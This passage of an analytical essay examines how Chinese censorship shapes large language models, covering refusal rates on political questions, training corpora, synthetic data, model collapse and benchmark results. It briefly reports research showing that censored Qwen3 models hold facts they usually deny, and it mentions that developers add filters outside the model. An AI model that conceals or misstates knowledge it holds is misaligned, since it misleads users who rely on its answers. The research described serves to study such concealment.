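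American models help isolate the effect of the data, because no Chinese regulator makes OpenAI or Anthropic censor their models' answers. Chinese models learn from similar web text, but their developers also train them to follow official rules. In another test by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. State news had apparently influenced GPT-4o too, so most of that gap must come from a different selection of text or later training.

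### Refusals follow the developer more than the language

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence on this gap. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

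When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Refusals were most common on questions about democracy movements, ethnic conflict and protests, and rare on questions about China's leaders and their policies.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate because they lacked the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan's figure may be low partly because it seldom answered. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

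To test whether training data explained the refusals, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, Chinese models should answer freely in English and American models should refuse often in Chinese, but neither happened. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two countries' models narrowed considerably. These results suggest that companies deliberately add most of the refusals to satisfy regulators.

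ChatGLM fits this explanation. The tested version was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the other three models. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

The language test also has a weakness as evidence about pretraining, because a developer that filters political material out of both its Chinese and its English text would produce a model that is ignorant in both languages. Missing text doesn't teach a model to refuse and is more likely to make it guess, so wrong answers are better evidence about the data than refusals are. But Pan and Xu acknowledge that wrong answers can come from either deliberate filtering of answers or thin training data, and the invented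 biography of Liu could be a result of either.

### Facts that are missing and facts that are suppressed

Post-training alone can make a chatbot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model ever learned the facts. Only missing knowledge would reflect damage to the pretraining data.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Alibaba's Qwen3 models sometimes correctly state facts they usually deny about famous subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. Those facts therefore reached the models in training, despite deletion on the Chinese web and the required filtering. They may have come from English text, however, so the finding can't show how much survives in Chinese.

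Chinese companies also act as if their models have learned information they are not allowed to output. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) found that five chat services, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, block some answers with filters outside the model.

This evidence contradicts Buccino's assertion that Chinese training data contains no criticism of the government. Censors want to keep out accounts of Tiananmen or Falun Gong that depart from the official version, but Qwen3 evidently learned from some. Even domestic Chinese text was never free of criticism. Pan and Xu cite a 2013 study by Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts, *How censorship in China allows government criticism but silences collective expression*, which found that censors were more concerned with posts that could bring people together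 for protests than with complaints about officials. Controls may have tightened since then. A weaker version of Buccino's claim, that criticism is scarcer in Chinese text than it would be with a free press, is much easier to defend.

The Qwen3 finding concerns subjects that journalists and historians abroad have documented at length. A local protest described only in Chinese posts that a platform later deleted is a harder case. Pan and Xu write that content about collective action is "largely absent" from Chinese corpora, but they infer this from research on censorship and did not search a corpus for it. Their questions include small events, such as a 2013 protest in a village in Xiamen, but researchers can write such questions and check the answers only if some record of the event survives.

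For events with few surviving records, comparing American and Chinese models would help explain why a model lacks the facts. If American models could state the facts and a Chinese model could not, even after its developer's restrictions had been removed, the developer had probably filtered out the relevant text or never collected it. If none of the models could, the text had probably disappeared from the web or was too rare for any model to learn from. The GPT models' error rate of 6 to 10% on Pan and Xu's questions may partly reflect such missing or rare text, along with ordinary mistakes.

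## What Chinese developers train on, and how well their models perform

Censored Chinese text affects a model more when it makes up a larger share of the training corpus. A model that learns programming from code and mathematics from English papers loses little in those subjects when a Chinese forum closes. None of the leading Chinese developers says what share of its training text is Chinese.

### What the developers disclose

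DeepSeek trained the two versions of its fourth model on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as its third. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the main kinds of text as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers. It also mentions a larger multilingual corpus, meant to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describe their training data in similar terms.

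| Model | Developer | Tokens | Languages | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 32–33 trillion | no shares given | removes mass-produced web text |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 28.5 trillion | no shares given | excluded from maths and science data, used in a later stage |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 trillion | 119 languages, no shares given | generated by earlier Qwen models |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 15.5 trillion | no shares given | rewrites factual and mathematical text |

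Alibaba has since become more secretive. It did not disclose the training data for Qwen3.5, which handles 201 languages, according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers*. Tencent describes its methods in more detail than its data mixture. For Hunyuan-A13B, it extracted 250 billion tokens of science, technology and mathematics text (*Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report*, 2026). For the earlier Hunyuan-Large, it used a model to write instructions, make them harder and answer them, then filtered the answers (*Hunyuan-Large*, 2024).

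The only official figure is much broader. According to TechNode, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that Chinese data makes up more than 60% of the training data for most Chinese models, and up to 80% for some.

That is hard to believe of the largest models. If 60% of GLM-5's tokens were Chinese, Zhipu would have needed 17 trillion of them after removing spam and duplicates, while leaving room for code. The middle estimate for all public Chinese text is about 14 trillion. A 60% share isn't impossible, because the highest estimate is 57 trillion, and companies can license private text or train on the same text more than once.

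Liu Liehong was probably counting all models equally, though, so a small model built for a hospital would count as much as DeepSeek's. He may also have been including data other than pretraining text. At the same press conference he said that China had built 35,000 datasets totalling more than 400 petabytes. That is over 11,000 times the size of CCI4.0, one of the largest open corpora for Chinese models, so most of it is very unlikely to be pretraining text. His statement could therefore be true of most Chinese models even if the leading ones use far less Chinese data.

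### Foreign text in a Chinese corpus

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the CCI4.0 corpus with a paper, *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that details how it was assembled. The corpus has 22.5 terabytes of English web text and 5.2 terabytes of Chinese, so Chinese makes up 19% of its web text. At three bytes per character, the Chinese part has about 1.7 trillion characters, and therefore at most roughly that many tokens. GLM-5 would have needed ten times as much Chinese text for its training data to be 60% Chinese.

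The English text comes from Nemotron-CC, a dataset the American chipmaker Nvidia made from Common Crawl. For the Chinese part, the team combined open Chinese datasets with the Chinese portions of multilingual ones. The Great Firewall did not prevent the team from getting any of this data.

The team then converted all the Chinese text to Simplified characters, removed passages containing sensitive words, and discarded documents shorter than 100 characters or longer than 20,000. Because of the conversion, text from Taiwan and Hong Kong that passes the word filter ends up in the same script as mainland text, so a model can no longer use the script to tell them apart.

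Liu and colleagues describe the sensitive-word filter as a step for the Chinese text only. They also scored documents for toxicity. But if they applied no similar word list to the English text, an English account of the Tiananmen crackdown could stay in the corpus even when the filter removed a Chinese one. That would fit the finding that Alibaba's Qwen3 models store facts that their answers usually contradict.

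### How English makes up for missing Chinese

A model uses the same parameters for every language. Learning to predict the next line of a computer program or an English proof strengthens the parameters it uses to keep track of quantities and follow steps in order. The model then has to learn to connect Chinese words to these abilities, which takes much less Chinese text than learning the abilities from scratch. Moonshot relies on this when it prepares mathematical text for Kimi K2 by translating good material from other languages into English.

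In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested how much English a corpus can contain before models get worse at other languages. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so that English displaced other text, the models' predictions in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40%, and then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, those predictions did not get worse even at 60% English.

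A Chinese developer can therefore add a great deal of English as long as it keeps enough Chinese. Another experiment by the same team suggests that English can also replace some of the missing text. The researchers replaced more and more of a model's training text in languages such as Polish and Ukrainian with either English or Russian. English worked about as well as Russian, which is much more closely related to those languages, until it made up half the corpus. Beyond that, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of the two was best.

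These models were small, and the main results are averages across languages, so the results don't show how much Chinese in particular gains. Transfer also works better for skills than for facts. A model can't learn from English text how a county court in Henan usually rules if only Chinese sources record it.

### Stretching scarce text

Developers who run short of good text can repeat it, but repetition soon stops helping. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a small model trained on repeated copies of just 0.4 billion tokens of human text, a twentieth of the amount considered ideal for its size. The model averaged 43.6% on a set of tests, compared with 48.4% for one that had as much fresh text as it could use.

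Rewriting works better. For Kimi K2, Moonshot cut long documents into pieces and had a model rewrite each piece in a new style or from another perspective. It then joined the pieces together and checked that the meaning had not changed. Moonshot tested the method on an early version of Kimi K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| original text, repeated 10 times | 23.76% |
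| one rewritten version, repeated 10 times | 27.39% |
| 10 rewritten versions, each used once | 28.94% |

The model was trained on the same facts in all three cases, and learned more of them when the wording varied. In practice, Moonshot rewrites each collection at most twice. It warns that rewriting can introduce invented facts, and says the method is still being studied at larger scales.

Rewriting helps with a shortage of text, but it can't repair political distortion. A faithful rewrite of a state news report keeps the report's slant, and a model may learn that slant more thoroughly from ten rewrites than from one original. A model also can't restore an article that a censor deleted before anyone collected it.

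Liu and colleagues use a different method to add 400 billion tokens of reasoning examples to CCI4.0. A Qwen model divides a document into sections and summarises each one. It then turns the summaries into a chain of reasoning and works out what question the document answers. Each example also contains the original document, so the added data includes human writing as well as the model's.

### Learning from American models

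Some American companies say that Chinese developers have also trained on the answers of American models, a form of distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting its models' answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its third model on OpenAI's output, but has acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

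The technical reports show a more limited use of American models. For GLM-5's post-training, Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model usually failed but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Zhipu therefore relied on American models to judge difficulty, but GLM-5 may not have learned from their answers. Companies also commonly distil their own models. Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models and combined their skills in Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling.

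If the accusations are true, test scores are weaker evidence about the Chinese text these models learned from. A Chinese model could reason well partly because it had copied a model trained on a different corpus.

### Does the firewall cause model collapse?

Buccino bases his argument on model collapse, which is a real effect. A model tends to reproduce common material and leave out rare material, so a second model trained on its output gets even less rare material.

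Suppose each model writes about a rare subject half as often as the subject appeared in its training data. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, the subject's share of the corpus falls to about a thousandth of its original level after ten generations. If half of each new corpus is new human writing, the share settles at two-thirds of the original level, and if only a tenth is, it settles at 18%. The halving is an assumption, but any steady inflow of human text stops the decline before it reaches zero.

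Chinese developers have a continuing supply of new human-written text, both from abroad and from the hundreds of millions of people who still write in Chinese online. They also filter their training data. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, and Zhipu keeps machine-written text out of its mathematics and science data.

Earlier experiments with very small models, summarised in *Qwenfant* (2026), also favour mixing real and synthetic text. The mixture made training more efficient, while synthetic text alone did not. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a corpus built entirely from synthetic text. A separate model that rates documents for educational value scored it higher than several large web corpora, but such a rating is weak evidence of what happens over many generations of models.

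American developers use machine-written text on a similar scale. A data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it, some in Mandarin, for Arcee's Trinity Large model (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). If machine-written text by itself caused collapse, American models would be at risk too.

Buccino's argument is more plausible if limited to subjects that censors suppress. Very little new Chinese writing on those subjects enters the training data, so the loss in the example above could continue almost unchecked. A Chinese model could then gradually lose what Chinese sources once recorded about a strike or a local scandal, even as it improved at everything else.

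### How well the models perform

Chinese models have come close to the best American ones. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. That put it third overall and first among open-weight models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It also led a public ranking of how well models build websites. Moonshot writes in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models Moonshot tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

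Chinese developers have made large gains within a year, despite any effect censorship has on their data. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 scored 42 on version 4.0 of the same index, and GLM-5 scored 50 in February 2026.

However, the index is a poor test of the quality of Chinese training data. Version 4.0 combined ten tests in areas such as programming, science and following instructions. None of them measures knowledge in Chinese, so a model whose Chinese training data was badly damaged could still do well on all ten.

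Liu and colleagues evaluated CCI4.0, a bilingual corpus, using two Chinese tests that are more relevant to the question, C-Eval and CMMLU. They trained half-billion-parameter models on different corpora and averaged each model's results on these two tests and eight English ones. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of CCI4.0 did about as well as one trained on 30 billion tokens of the best English text from Nemotron-CC. CCI4.0 also beat an older Chinese corpus. A corpus can therefore pass through a Chinese sensitive-word filter and still train a small model efficiently. The comparison doesn't show that the Chinese text was as good as the English, because averaging over two languages favours a bilingual corpus.

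A high score on C-Eval or CMMLU would not rule out damage from censorship. Both use multiple-choice questions like those in school, university and professional exams, and textbooks cover most of the answers. C-Eval includes questions on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, for which official texts are the right training data. Questions about regional news, court practice or the history of a particular company would be more likely to reveal gaps left by deletion.

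### Why the gap is hard to interpret

A remaining gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that the Chinese data is damaged, because Chinese developers have much less computing power. American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it ran short of computing power.

DeepSeek trained the two versions of DeepSeek-V4 on almost the same amount of text, and it describes a single corpus for both. The smaller version uses 13 billion parameters per token and the larger one uses 49 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used for each one, so the larger version took nearly four times as much. If the larger version is better, the reason is its size and the computation used to train it. A company without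 enough chips has to settle for the smaller model, however good its text is.

Comparing Chinese with American models also understates the damage from censorship, because American developers crawl the same Chinese web. When a platform deletes a post, OpenAI can't collect it either, and American models also contain traces of state-coordinated news. If models from both countries lack information about an event in a Chinese town, the comparison shows no gap.

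Censorship can put Chinese developers at a particular disadvantage because they have to filter their data by Chinese rules and may depend more on Chinese text. If censorship made Chinese text 10% less useful, a corpus that is 5% Chinese would lose 0.5% of its value, while one with Liu Liehong's figure of 60% would lose 6%. At the 19% found in CCI4.0's web text, the loss would be about 2%, before counting anything that English text or rewriting makes up for.

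Chinese developers also have advantages with Chinese text. Tencent may be able to train on WeChat articles that no American company can obtain, and the vocabularies of Chinese models contain far less spam than GPT-4o's. These advantages could outweigh what the filters remove on ordinary Chinese subjects, but are much less likely to on politics, where the filters remove the independent accounts a developer would need.
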